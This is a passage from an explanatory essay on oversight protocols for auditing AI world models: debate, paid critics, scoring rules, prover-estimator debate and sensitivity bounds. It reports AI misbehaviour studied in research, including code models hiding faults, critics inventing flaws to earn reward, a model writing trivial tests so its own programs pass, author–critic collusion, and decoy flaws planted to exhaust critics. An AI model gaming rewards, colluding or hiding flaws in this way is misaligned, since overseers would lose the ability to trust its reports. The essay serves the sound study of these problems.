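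For a general gap of 400 points, the estimated success rates were 51.7 per cent for debate, 13.5 per cent for the party game Mafia, 10.0 per cent for finding a hidden fault in code and 9.4 per cent for preventing a simulated AI escape. The rates fall further as the gap widens. The debate figure is close to no oversight at all, because a judge who tosses a coin would win half of all debates. Random play almost never wins the other games, so debate's higher rate doesn't show that it works better.

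The code game is the closest to an audit of a world model. One model plants a fault that ordinary tests don't reveal, and another has to flag the program as suspicious. Greater general ability helped the attackers more than the inspectors. Stronger attackers were more likely to produce a fault that worked, but they weren't better at hiding it. The 10 per cent figure is an extrapolation from the fitted lines. In the actual games, even the strongest attackers didn't clearly win more than half the time against the weakest inspectors.

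A critic with no advantage over the judge has nothing to add, so a smaller gap in ability isn't always better. Carro and colleagues tentatively suggest that debate works best at intermediate gaps. Claude Sonnet 4 may have been too close to the debaters in ability to benefit, and Gemma too weak to assess their arguments. But human judges benefited even though their gap was probably the largest, so differences in general ability can't fully explain the results.

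Evidence from real use would help, but there may be none yet. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield wrote in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (October 2026) that no frontier AI laboratory had been documented using such protocols in production. A laboratory could be using them without disclosing it.

### Objections that a weak judge can settle

A judge doesn't have to follow a critic's whole argument if a small check can settle the matter. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) analyses when a person with limited time can rely on such checks. One example is a conference schedule that an AI system claims is free of conflicts. If the schedule must meet 50 requirements and breaks one, checking one requirement at random will find the conflict only 2 per cent of the time.

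The organiser could check all 50, but each check is another chance to make a mistake. If each check has a 1 per cent error rate and one failed check is enough to reject the schedule, the organiser would wrongly reject a perfect schedule about 39 per cent of the time. A critic who names the two clashing entries reduces the work to one comparison. The theory requires a known limit on how often a check can pass a false claim. Zhang and colleagues tested their approach only with AI systems in the human's role.

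In a contest over a world model, the judge has even less to do when a critic supplies a runnable counterexample, because a program can settle the dispute by running it. This also avoids the problem of judges who only summarise the objection. In the successful pairs that Elasky and colleagues studied, critics also gave the judge something specific to check, such as an input on which the code failed.

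Judges need to know much more to assess objections about plausibility. Suppose a critic argues that spray from a wet road hides the car's brake lights, so the van's driver reacts late. As with any missing factor, the judge would need to know how often this happens and whether it changes the outcome.

The critic can still turn part of this objection into a check that a program can run. After the last repair for a level wet road, the proof assumed that the van's driver reacts within one second, and the van stopped about 20 centimetres behind the car. At 11.7 m/s, a further delay of 0.02 seconds uses up that margin. With a reaction time of 1.1 seconds, the van would need about a metre more than the available distance to stop. A program can confirm this, so the judge only has to decide whether spray causes a delay. A test with drivers on a wet track could answer that better than more argument.

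## How should AI critics be rewarded?

A track test in spray costs money, so the people running the contest can use rewards to encourage critics to ask for one only if their objection has a fair chance of being right. A human critic's reward is usually money, while an AI critic's is usually a number that the training process uses to reinforce whatever behaviour earned it. An operator can also use that number to decide which critics get more computing time.

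| Reward | What it encourages | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed sum per confirmed flaw | Searching widely | Ten trivial flaws pay more than one serious flaw |
| Whatever the author loses (zero-sum) | Attacking the author's work hard | The critic gains nothing by confirming sound work, and the author has a reason to hide flaws |
| More for severe flaws | Looking for dangerous flaws | Critics exaggerate |
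| A score for probability forecasts | Stating doubts honestly | Somebody has to find out the truth |
| Agreement with other critics (peer prediction) | Careful reports when nobody can find out the truth | Critics who share an error earn money from it |

### When an objection is worth filing

Suppose a valid objection earns B, a false alarm costs C and silence earns nothing. If the critic thinks its objection has a probability p of being right, it can expect to gain pB − (1 − p)C by filing it. This is positive when

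$$p > \frac{C}{B + C}.$$

The threshold is 1/6 when B = 10 and C = 2, and 1/2 when B = C = 10. A critic that thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that spray delays the van's driver would file the objection under the first scheme but not the second.

The best threshold depends on how much it costs to check the objection. If a real flaw is worth 50 times the cost of checking for it, the judge should want to hear every objection with more than a 2 per cent chance of being right. For B = 10, this threshold requires a penalty of about 0.2. The penalty can be close to zero when a program can check the objection, but it should be higher when checking requires a track test.

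Some developers train critics with equal rewards and penalties. *SWE-Critix* (2026) describes a critic that predicts whether a coding agent's work will pass its tests. It receives +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one, so it does best by reporting a failure whenever it estimates that failure is more likely than success. Equal rewards and penalties make sense if both errors are equally bad, but in a safety audit a missed flaw is usually worse than a false alarm. *ReCrit* (2026) uses unequal rewards, which depend on whether an answer is right before and after criticism. It gives the largest reward for correcting a wrong answer and the largest penalty for making a correct one wrong.

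### A bounty without a penalty

If there is no penalty for false alarms, a critic does best to file any objection that takes almost no effort to write and has some chance of being right, however small. Bug bounties, which are standing offers of money for reports of security flaws, come close to having no such penalty.

Daniel Stenberg's *The pressure* and earlier blog posts describe the bug bounty for curl, the data-transfer program he founded. The bounty began in April 2019, led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and paid out more than $100,000. In its earlier years, over 15 per cent of reports were real vulnerabilities, but in 2025, as people sent in more AI-written reports, the share fell below 5 per cent. False reports took almost no effort to send, but the curl team spent a long time disproving each one.

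The project tried several remedies. According to the news site LWN, Stenberg added a form that asked reporters whether they had used AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Banning people didn't work well either, because they could open a new account the next day. He decided against an entrance fee because international payments are complicated and a fee might keep out people with real findings. The project stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026.

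The number of reports fell at first but soon rose again. In April, Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. Almost all of them involved AI, but 15 to 16 per cent were now real vulnerabilities. By May the project was getting more than one report a day, and in the summer it stopped accepting them until 3 August (Stenberg, *curl summer of bliss*, 2026). The October release fixed 22 vulnerabilities (Stenberg, *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*).

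It is unclear whether ending the payments improved the reports, because AI tools were also improving during those months and curl changed its reporting platform twice. Other projects that paid bounties, including Ruby and Rails, had not seen a similar flood in the year before curl's bounty ended. It is clearer that judges can run out of time even if most objections are good and nobody pays for them.

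The operator of a contest between AI systems can impose penalties more easily than curl could, because the operator chooses the critics and none of them can re-enter under another name.

### Paying more for serious flaws

Higher rewards for severe flaws seem to attract more reports of them. In July 2024, Google raised its bounties by up to 200 per cent for the flaws with the highest impact. Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025) found in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* that the company received more high-value reports afterwards. This is a before-and-after comparison at one company, so other changes may have contributed.

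Rewarding critics by the severity of the flaws they report also encourages them to exaggerate. LWN quotes Stenberg complaining that reporters label every report critical. The judge should therefore decide how severe a flaw is, and an objection that makes no practical difference should receive no reward.

AI critics can overstate trivial flaws even when nobody is paying them. In autumn 2026, Anthropic's automated scanner sent the curl project a list of 45 supposed vulnerabilities, 44 of which it rated as low severity. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reports the team's verdicts:

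| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Real vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The change recommended in the wrong finding would have introduced the vulnerability it was meant to fix. Most of the other findings were real faults that the scanner had put in the wrong category. Stenberg notes that the project had recently raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability, which made the scanner look worse. The same tool had also helped someone at Anthropic find one of the worst curl vulnerabilities in a long time, so ignoring the tool would be a mistake.

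Limiting the number of objections may work better than excluding critics that raise trivial ones. If each critic can file only ten objections per round, each trivial one takes a slot that could have gone to a serious one. The critic could list any further objections in an appendix, which the judge would read only if time allowed.

### Rewarding honest probabilities

Judges can set priorities more easily if critics report how confident they are. Suppose a critic reports a probability r that its objection is right, and a test later shows whether it is. A scoring rule is called proper if the critic gets the best expected score by reporting the probability it actually assigns.

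The Brier score is a common example. It charges the critic (1 − r)² if the objection is right and r² if it is wrong. If the critic believes the probability is p, its expected penalty is

$$p(1-r)^2 + (1-p)r^2 = (r-p)^2 + p(1-p),$$

which is smallest when r = p. A critic that sees a 30 per cent chance that spray delays the driver expects a penalty of 0.21 if it says so, and 0.57 if it claims 90 per cent.

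Small changes to the formula can remove this property. If the penalty were the plain difference between r and the outcome (1 if the objection is right, 0 if it is wrong), the same critic would do best by stating a probability of zero. The judge would then not learn that the critic saw a 30 per cent chance that the objection was right.

If critics give honest probabilities for their objections, the judge can multiply each probability by the severity of the alleged flaw and test the objections that score highest. The judge should also test a few others at random, because critics would otherwise have no reason to be honest about objections they expect nobody to test.

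Scoring rules work only for questions that somebody can eventually answer. Nobody can confirm that a world model has no flaws, so the judge can't fairly score a forecast that it has none. The judge can instead ask whether a braking test will confirm an objection, or whether another critic will find a serious flaw within a week.

### When nobody can find out the truth

Peer prediction scores critics by comparing their reports with one another. Rewarding agreement alone doesn't work, because critics could all get the full reward by always reporting "no flaw." A better version subtracts the agreement expected by chance. It rewards two critics for how often their verdicts on the same part of the model match, minus how often one critic's verdict on one part matches the other's verdict on a different part.

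Suppose half the parts have flaws, and two critics each judge parts correctly 80 per cent of the time, independently of each other. Their verdicts match 68 per cent of the time when they judge the same part (0.8² + 0.2²) and 50 per cent of the time when they judge different parts. Each critic's reward is the difference, 0.18. Two critics that always say "no flaw" agree 100 per cent of the time in both comparisons, so their reward is zero.

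But critics can earn more by agreeing on something irrelevant. If they flag every part that has an odd number of lines, and half the parts do, their answers match every time on the same part and half the time on different parts, so each earns 0.5. They don't have to plan this, because similar training could give them the same bad habit. If only one critic notices the van, it loses money by disagreeing with the rest. Peer prediction is therefore poorly suited to finding omitted variables, but it may work better for routine questions, such as how severe a confirmed flaw is.

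### Why critics stop looking

Rewards for finding flaws get weaker as the author improves. Suppose a world model has a flaw with probability q, a search finds an existing flaw with probability 0.4, and the critic earns 10 for it. The expected reward is

$$q \times 0.4 \times 10 = 4q.$$

The critic's expected reward is 2 if q, the chance of a flaw, is 0.5, but only 0.08 if q is 0.02. If the computing time for the search costs 0.5, the critic makes a profit on average in the first case and a loss in the second. It breaks even at q = 0.125, so a critic that maximizes only its profit would stop searching when the chance of a flaw was still almost one in eight.

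A higher reward would make the search worthwhile only if it exceeded 62.5 at q = 0.02, or 1,250 at q = 0.001. It would also encourage false alarms. With B = 62.5 and C still at 2, a critic can expect to gain by filing any objection with more than about a 3 per cent chance of being right, so the penalty has to rise with the reward.

A similar problem arises in training, where a critic that almost never succeeds has little to learn from. *An Iterative Test-and-Repair Framework for Competitive Code Generation* (2026) describes an AI critic that writes tests to expose bugs in a repaired program. Most tests don't trigger the few bugs that remain, so the critic would rarely earn a reward. The framework therefore also rewards tests that expose bugs in other faulty versions of the program.

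### Planting flaws on purpose

An operator can do something similar in a contest by planting flaws. Suppose the operator plants one in a quarter of the models, and critics are as likely to find it as a real one. The planted flaws add 0.25 × 0.4 × 10 = 1 to the expected reward, raising it from 0.08 to 1.08 at q = 0.02, which is more than the search costs. With these numbers, planting flaws in about 11 per cent of the models would be enough to cover that cost.

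Seeding flaws works only if critics can't tell the seeded flaws from real ones. If the operator always creates a flaw by changing one number, a critic could learn to look only for inconsistent numbers. It would find every seeded flaw with little effort, but the seeding would give it no more reason to look for a missing van.

Real mistakes make better seeded flaws, so the operator could take the van out of the repaired car model, along with every reference to it, and see whether new critics notice. Several different AI systems could write other seeded flaws. The operator could also train a program to tell seeded flaws from natural ones, because if it succeeds, critics can probably learn to do the same. The operator must record every seeded flaw and remove them all before anyone uses the model. Seeding is limited to the kinds of flaws that someone has already thought of.

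### How developers train critics

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to produce the flaws itself. The model wrote solutions to grade-school mathematics problems in one of two roles. It earned rewards in the "helpful" role for correct solutions that convinced a smaller language model, the checker, and in the "sneaky" role for wrong solutions that did so. The researchers trained the checker to tell correct solutions from wrong ones.

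Over several rounds, the checker became harder to fool and the sneaky model's mistakes became subtler. People with limited time got worse at spotting those mistakes but better at judging the helpful solutions. The training made solutions easier to check, but a model trained only to get the right answer solved more problems. The method requires problems with known answers, and the checker gives only a score, which doesn't show where the mistake is.

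A critic that describes mistakes can still get the score right and invent the details. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports this weakness in its own training method. The critic reads a mathematical proof, lists its problems and grades it 0, 0.5 or 1. At first, its reward depended only on a format check and how close its grade came to an expert's. If a proof deserved 0, the critic could earn the full reward by giving it 0 for a mistake that didn't exist.

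A second language model checked whether the problems the critic reported were real and justified its grade. The critic's reward was multiplied by this model's score, so a correct grade based entirely on invented problems earned little or nothing. The critiques' average quality score rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the grades were as accurate as before. However, the second model both provided the reward and measured the improvement, so some of the gain may reflect what that model scores highly.

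Shao and colleagues also rewarded the author for admitting mistakes. The author writes a proof and then assesses it. The proof counts for 76 per cent of the reward and the assessment for 24 per cent. An author that submits a worthless proof but describes its faults accurately can still earn the 24 per cent, but earns nothing if it claims the proof is perfect. The author of a world model could earn similar credit by listing doubtful assumptions before the critics find them.

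In the last two rounds of training, AI systems replaced the human experts who had labelled the proofs. The critic examined each new proof many times, and the second model checked any problems the critic reported. If none held up, the proof counted as correct. Shao and colleagues report that these labels agreed well with expert judgements. But if the critic misses a flaw every time, the proof gets the wrong label, and the next critic loses reward for noticing the flaw.

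The resulting model scored 118 out of 120 on the problems from the 2024 Putnam, a difficult mathematics contest for undergraduates, and experts checked its best proofs. This suggests that the critic is good enough to help an author improve, but doesn't show what share of flaws the critic finds.

*Critique-RL* (2025) tested three versions of rewarding a critic when its comments lead the author to a better answer, and none of them made the critic good at telling right answers from wrong ones. One possible reason is that this reward also depends on how well the author uses the comments.

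Training critics directly on program tests has produced clearer gains. *RM-RF* (2026) describes UTRL, a method in which one language model writes programs and another writes tests to expose their bugs. A small test writer trained this way (about three billion parameters) produced better tests than GPT-4.1, a much more capable general-purpose model from 2025.

### Winning without being right

All these rewards depend on somebody recognising a valid objection. If the judge makes mistakes, a critic may earn more by exploiting them. Filing an objection that the critic knows to be false pays off if the judge upholds such objections more often than C/(B + C), which is the threshold from earlier. With B = 10 and C = 2, a judge who upholds one false objection in five gives the critic an average profit of 0.4 on each one:

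$$0.2 \times 10 - 0.8 \times 2 = 0.4.$$

A critic could therefore keep increasing its reward by sending this judge more false objections. Raising C to 10 would make this strategy lose reward, but it would also stop honest critics from raising objections they are less than 50 per cent sure about.

Random audits are a more precise remedy. Suppose experts re-examine 10 per cent of the upheld objections, and the critic loses 100 instead of gaining 10 for each one they find false. Each deliberately false objection then loses the critic 1.8 on average. An honest critic whose objections are sometimes wrong also loses some reward, but much less than a critic that relies on fooling the judge.

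It is better still to reward the critic only after a program or a measurement has confirmed the flaw. If a judge has to decide, the judge should check the critic's claim directly, because Elasky and colleagues found that critics helped only the judges who did so.

### Setting the critic against the author

A zero-sum contest gives the author a reason to avoid flaws and the critic a reason to expose them, but both sides might do better by being dishonest. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) proves that the right rules can make honesty the best strategy for each side, whatever the other side does.

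In their example, a claim counts as true if most of the published papers on a subject are correct and support it. Alice, the author, says that two-thirds of them do. If the claim is false, she must have wrongly counted at least a sixth of all the papers as support. If Bob, the critic, picks one of her supporting papers at random, he has at least a one in four chance of exposing a false statement. With 16 independent picks, his chance is about 99 per cent.

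If Alice says that only 50 of 99 papers support the claim, a single mistake would overturn it, and Bob might have to check all 50. The rules therefore let Bob win by showing that her argument is this fragile. Under the same rule, someone who builds a world model could lose if its safety guarantee required 50 rough estimates to all be right. But the proof assumes that the judge answers the small questions correctly, so it doesn't protect against a judge who is easy to fool.

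An author can also distract critics by adding easy flaws for them to find. Suppose the contest ends after ten upheld objections. The author could put ten wrong numbers in the model as decoys, and critics would collect their rewards for those before anyone noticed the missing van. If the author loses 10 for each upheld objection, the decoys lose them 100 in total. That is worthwhile if they would have lost 200 for the missing van, but not if they would have lost only 10. Payment by severity can therefore make decoys more attractive.

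The operator can remove most of this advantage by not ending contests after a fixed number of objections. Once the author has fixed the easy flaws, critics should search the new version. Rewarding critics less for each further flaw of the same kind would also encourage them to look for flaws other than wrong numbers.

### Collusion between author and critic

Suppose approval of the model is worth 100 to the author, while the critic would earn 10 by exposing a flaw. The author could offer the critic 20 to stay silent, and both would be better off. The contest's own rewards are still zero-sum, but the two sides share an interest outside it. An AI author and an AI critic could share such an interest without any payment, for example if they were copies of the same model with the same goal.

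*Code-A1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple form of this problem in training. When one language model writes both a program and its tests, and can see the program while writing the tests, it learns to write trivial tests that the program passes. The reward for passing them makes up for the penalty for weak testing. This needs no secret agreement, because a single model collects the rewards for both the program and the tests.

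Their remedy is to train two separate models with opposing rewards. One model, the author, writes programs and is rewarded more when they pass tests. The other, the critic, writes the tests and is rewarded more when the programs fail. The critic's reward depends equally on whether its tests are valid and how difficult they are. When only validity was rewarded, the tests became trivial. Rewarding only difficulty made training unstable, and a combined measure of test quality fell from 7.14 to 3.94.

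The researchers compared this with a single model that couldn't see the program when it wrote the tests, which also prevents collusion.

| Model size (parameters) | Author's score: one model, program hidden | Author's score: two models, program visible |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 55.88% | 56.95% |
| 3 billion | 64.67% | 66.15% |
| 7 billion | 70.39% | 70.72% |

The improvements are small, particularly for the largest model. But critics seem to benefit from seeing the author's work. When the researchers hid the program from the separate critic, the smallest author model's score fell from 56.95 to 55.00 per cent. The experiment also had the advantage of a correct program to check every test, which a contest over a world model would lack.

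Separate rewards may not be enough to prevent collusion between more capable systems that can recognise a shared interest. The researcher Eric Drexler argues that developers can still make collusion hard by using many AI systems with different training, knowledge and roles, and by restricting how those systems communicate and what they remember about one another. A contest could follow this advice by choosing critics from several developers, hiding the critics' identities from the author and letting them submit objections only through a fixed form.

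Using more critics makes collusion less likely to succeed, because a single honest critic is enough to expose a flaw. If each of ten critics independently had a 90 per cent chance of joining a conspiracy, the chance that all ten joined would be only 35 per cent. Each critic would also have a reason to break the agreement, since doing so would earn it the reward. But language models from different companies already make many of the same mistakes, and they might also respond in the same way to an opportunity to collude. If all ten made the same decision, the chance that they all joined would still be 90 per cent.

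The operator can test for some kinds of collusion by adding a flaw to the model without telling the author and seeing which critics fail to report it. A failure to report the flaw is weak evidence of collusion on its own, since an honest critic may miss it. A critic that finds such flaws in other authors' models but repeatedly misses similar ones in one author's models would deserve investigation.

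## Can a flaw be hidden where no critic can find it?

A critic that keeps missing flaws may be colluding with the author, or it may be honest but unable to find them. Some false arguments contain an error that neither their author nor an equally able critic can feasibly locate. Researchers call these obfuscated arguments.

### Physics debates between people

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes experiments in which people debated physics problems in front of human judges. The judges had passed a short test of critical reasoning but got at least one easy physics question wrong, so the debaters probably knew more physics than the judges.

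Dishonest debaters found several tricks, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them. For example, a debater could use a vague word and later choose whichever meaning suited the argument. When the debaters are AIs, the opponent can counter this by cross-examining a saved copy of the debater that hasn't seen the rest of the debate. If the copy explains the word differently, the judge can see the inconsistency.

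The researchers had no remedy for long arguments in which almost every step was true and neither debater could identify the false one. The honest debater knew the conclusion was wrong but could only say that each step had a small chance of being false.

Such arguments are easy to build. Suppose an author has to defend the false claim that the van won't hit the car. The critic is sure that it will, but only from experience with thousands of similar cases, which it can't easily explain to the judge. Neither side can find out whether the van has automatic emergency braking. The author makes two claims:

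1. The van has automatic emergency braking.
2. If the van has automatic emergency braking, it won't hit the car.

If the van has the system, the second claim is false. If it doesn't, the first is false and the second is true. This is because in logic an "if" claim counts as true when its condition isn't met. So exactly one of the two is false, but the critic can't tell which. The author can defend each claim with two more of the same kind, which leaves one false claim among four, then one among eight. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and a judge who checks one at random has a 0.1 per cent chance of finding the false one.

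Honest arguments can be just as long and fragile as obfuscated ones, so a judge can't use these features to tell them apart. In one honest argument from the physics debates, the debaters had written out about 30 steps, which was less than half of the total. On the steps they had broken down fully, the two sides' largest disagreement was over whether a claim was about 100 or 96 per cent likely. The judge would often have needed to be at least 99 per cent sure of a step to favour the honest side. A judge who checks individual steps will find that all of them are correct in an honest argument and nearly all of them are correct in an obfuscated one.

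This evidence comes only from a small set of physics questions. Barnes and Christiano had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the errors. AI systems may also be better or worse than people at hiding errors.

### Knowing that an error exists

The clearest example comes from prime numbers. If n is a prime greater than 2, dividing 2ⁿ⁻¹ by n always leaves a remainder of 1. For n = 91 the remainder is 64, so 91 can't be prime. The calculation proves that 91 has smaller factors without revealing that they are 7 and 13. Better tests of this kind work quickly even on numbers with hundreds of digits, but nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to find the factors of such numbers. The security of RSA, a widely used encryption system, depends on this difficulty.

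Suppose an author claims that a 600-digit number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. The author divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims of each range that it contains no actual factor. The critic runs a quick primality test and knows that at least one of these ten claims is false. But it can't tell which one without finding a factor, which nobody can do.

In the prime-counting debate that Irving and colleagues described, Bob could always pick the false half because he could count the primes himself. Their theoretical results likewise assume debaters with unlimited computing power. Real critics have limited computing power, while an author needs very little to make ten claims about ranges, whether true or false.

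In this case, the critic could expose the bluff by multiplying two primes it chose itself and asking a fresh copy of the author about the ranges for that number. If the copy again claims that no range contains a factor, the critic can disprove the claim by producing one. But the copy could answer "I don't know", and for most questions nobody knows how to construct a convincing substitute with a known answer.

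Barnes and Christiano didn't expect the prime example to defeat a debate, because the judge could learn that checking a primality test is much easier than finding factors. They worried more about the physics arguments, where they saw no such difference. They concluded that judges can trust an argument only if it is short enough to search for a single flaw, or robust enough that it fails only if it has many flaws. Theorists have since worked on both conditions.

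### Writing out every step

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes a protocol in which the author writes out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. The critic reads all of it and names one wrong step, and the judge checks only that step. The protocol is "doubly efficient" because it limits the work of both the honest debater and the judge. For an argument of T steps, the honest debater's work grows roughly in proportion to T log T, even if its opponent has unlimited computing power, and the number of human judgements doesn't grow with T.

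Obfuscation fails here because every step is small enough for the critic to predict what a person would say about it. An author who claimed the 600-digit number was prime would have to write out more trial divisions than there are atoms in the universe, while the critic could give a short proof that it isn't.

The protocol also covers steps on which people disagree. Suppose the author, an AI system, reviews research on whether caffeine helps students learn. It excludes one study and predicts that three-quarters of human raters would find a clear flaw in that study's methods. If the critic objects, the judge asks the raters, and the author wins if the share who find a clear flaw is close enough to three-quarters.

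This version also assumes that shifting the probability of each human judgement by at most ε changes the probability of reaching the final conclusion by at most Kε, where K is a fixed number. Without such a limit, tiny errors in thousands of steps could add up to a wrong answer. The number of human judgements grows with K², so the method saves work only if K is much smaller than the square root of T. The theorem shows how the number of judgements grows, but the constants are far too large for direct use. With those in the published protocol, even K = 1 requires about 20 million samples of human judgement to settle one objection.

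The larger difficulty is writing everything out. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that a very capable AI system may do calculations that have no reasonably short version people could check. Software would need documentation that already answers any plausible objection to any piece of the code. A world model written as a program, with a list of assumptions, comes closer to this standard than most arguments do. But the reasons for believing an assumption, such as that wet roads allow 4 m/s², usually come from tests and studies that nobody has written out step by step.

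### Letting the critic be unsure

Prover-estimator debate, first published in 2025, allows shorter arguments by changing the critic's task. The critic no longer has to find the false step. It only has to say how likely each one is to be true:

1. The author breaks the claim into subclaims.
2. The critic gives a probability for each.
3. The author picks a subclaim whose probability it considers wrong, states whether the figure is too high or too low, and breaks that subclaim down further.
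4. In the last round, the judge decides a subclaim directly, and the protocol compares the critic's probability with the verdict.

The author earns a reward for correctly predicting the direction of the critic's error, and the reward grows with the size of the error. Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither side knows which. The critic gives each a 10 per cent chance of being false. Whichever subclaim the author picks is probably true, so the critic's estimate is off by only 0.1. If the author splits that subclaim in the same way, the error is at most 0.01. The author therefore earns almost nothing from this argument. But if the critic gave a claim the author could prove only a 50 per cent chance of being true, the author would earn a substantial reward.

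Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that this game has two properties. Completeness, which protects honest authors, means that an author who can answer all of its own subclaims correctly, and whose argument is stable, can earn a guaranteed minimum average reward against any critic, however powerful. Soundness, which protects the judge, means that for every dishonest author, some critic with not much more computing power than the author keeps the author's average reward low, even if the subclaims are obfuscated.

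An argument is stable if small doubts about the subclaims can cause only a small doubt about the conclusion. The number ρ (rho) measures how much the doubt can grow. If each of the author's answers has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong. When a conclusion depends on ten steps all being true, ρ is 10, so a 1 per cent doubt about each step can add up to a 10 per cent doubt about the conclusion. When a conclusion needs the support of most published studies and two-thirds of them support it, ρ is 4, so a 1 per cent doubt about each study adds up to at most 4 per cent, however many studies there are.

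Only completeness requires stability. If an honest author can't find a stable argument for a true claim, the author loses, so the protocol can reject a sound world model. For safety work, this is a better mistake than accepting a flawed one.

The July 2026 version reports that an earlier preprint had an error in its main theorem because of how it defined stability. The old definition used conditional probabilities, which take the answers to other subclaims into account, while the corrected one uses the probability of each subclaim on its own. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error. The 2023 paper's main theorem on uncertain judgements is less likely to contain such a mistake, because a slightly different version of it was also proved in Lean.

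Soundness is also a weaker guarantee than it may seem. It holds on average over many questions, so a dishonest author could still win on some of them. The bound on the critic's size contains the factor 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of subclaims at each step. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. The proof shows that a suitable critic of limited size exists, but its procedure for building one needs the true answers, so nobody can run it. Developers would still have to find such a critic through training.

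Developers could at least check whether that training had worked, because the theory gives a threshold for the author's average reward. But the threshold can be very low. For ρ = 4 and three rounds of breaking claims down, an honest author is guaranteed a reward of only 1/256.

### Arguments that one error can overturn

A later protocol by Li and colleagues covers the same arguments but gives a guarantee for each question rather than on average. The critic works out how many of the author's subclaims would have to be wrong to overturn the conclusion, then picks one at random to examine. It doesn't estimate how likely any claim is to be true.

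In the example of the published papers, checking one at random had at least a one in four chance of exposing a false claim that two-thirds of them gave support. When the author claimed support from only 50 of the 99 papers, the critic could reject the argument as too sensitive without finding a mistake.

When all the items count equally, the sensitivity is

$$\rho = \frac{\text{number of items said to hold}}{\text{number of errors needed to overturn the conclusion}}.$$

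For the first argument this is (2/3)/(1/6) = 4, and for the second it is 50/1 = 50. If the conclusion is false, a random pick finds an error with a probability of at least 1/ρ. If some items matter more than others, the critic weights them so that every set of errors that could overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The sensitivity is the smallest combined weight of all items that meets this condition, and the critic picks items in proportion to their weights. Linear programming, a standard optimisation method, finds the weights.

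Judges can't always check a paper directly, so the author may have to break that claim down too. With d levels, a false conclusion gives the critic at least a 1/ρᵈ chance of reaching a false claim at the bottom. For ρ = 4 and three levels, that is 1/64, so running the debate 293 times would give a 99 per cent chance of catching the author at least once. By comparison, if each claim depends on 99 others, there are 970,299 claims at the bottom. If ρ were 50, the chance per debate could be as low as 1 in 125,000.

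Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol of this kind can do fundamentally better. If every level has a sensitivity of at least ρ, a checker that is right 99 per cent of the time needs at least 0.98ρᵈ human judgements, or 63 in the example. This is because changing the answers to a small set of questions at the bottom can reverse the conclusion. A checker that asks too few questions will probably miss that set, and then it gets the same answers whether the conclusion is true or false.

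The limit applies when human judgement is a black box, meaning that the protocol has access to people's answers to questions but not to how they arrive at them. Mathematicians can get around such limits when they have the full definition of a problem, because some efficient methods of proof use that definition. Nobody can write out a full definition of human judgement.

The guarantees also assume that the judge answers the final questions correctly. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) study AI systems that learn from the judge's verdicts. They construct problems that the debaters could learn after d mistakes with a perfect judge. If the judge gets k verdicts wrong, the number of mistakes grows at least in proportion to d × k. With d = 10, for example, each wrong verdict could cause on the order of ten mistakes. These are worst cases, so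 ordinary problems may lead to fewer mistakes.

### What this implies for world models

None of this theory deals with world models directly, so applying it to them is an inference. A safety claim that needs all 1,000 of its assumptions to hold is as sensitive as a claim about 1,000 assumptions can be. The table compares it with other claims. It assumes that each claim is false and that the author says all the listed items hold.

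| Safety claim | Errors needed to make it false | ρ | Chance that one random check finds an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of 1,000 assumptions must hold | 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| At least 901 of 1,000 must hold | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| At least two of three must hold | 2 | 1.5 | 67% |
| Any one of three protective layers is enough | 3 | 1 | 100% |

The percentages are minimums, because a false claim may contain more errors than it must. For the second claim, 44 random checks would have a 99 per cent chance of finding an error. If the first contains a single error, 100 different checks would have only a 10 per cent chance of finding it.

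Grouping the assumptions doesn't help. An author could split the 1,000 in half and keep halving the groups, so that no step depends on more than two claims. Each step then has a sensitivity of only 2, but the sensitivities multiply across ten levels to 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

Margins help. The repaired car drives at 11.7 m/s and brakes at 3.6 m/s², and the van stops about 20 centimetres behind it. Three of the assumptions are that the van stays ten metres behind the car, reacts within one second and can brake at 4 m/s². A substantial error in any of these leads to a collision, so ρ is 3.

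Now suppose that both vehicles drive at 8 m/s (29 km/h) and the car brakes at 2 m/s². The car stops in 20 metres, within its limit of 25. The van needs 16 metres to stop and has 26 available. It would need 24 metres if its driver took two seconds to react, and also 24 if the only error were that it could brake at just 2 m/s². If it follows two metres behind instead of ten, it has 18 metres available and still needs only 16. No single error of this size causes a collision, but any two together do. The sensitivity falls from 3 to 1.5. If the safety claim is false, the chance that one random check exposes an error rises from at least one in three to at least two in three.

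The errors don't have to be independent for this to work. Heavy rain could both delay the driver and weaken the van's brakes, making a collision more likely. But the errors would be no harder to find, because the critic would still have at least a two in three chance of picking one of them.

Random checks cover only the assumptions on the author's list. The original model left out the van and had no assumption about vehicles behind the car, so sampling could not have revealed the omission. Checks also have to be feasible. A judge who picks "the driver reacts within one second" needs a test with real drivers to check it.

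The mathematical proofs in a safety case can't have margins for error, because a proof fails if any step is wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future protocols use Lean to prove mathematical subclaims and reserve debate for claims that rest on uncertain evidence. For a world model, Lean would verify the long chain of calculations, while the assumptions about roads and drivers would need enough margin to survive a few errors.

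### Backdoors

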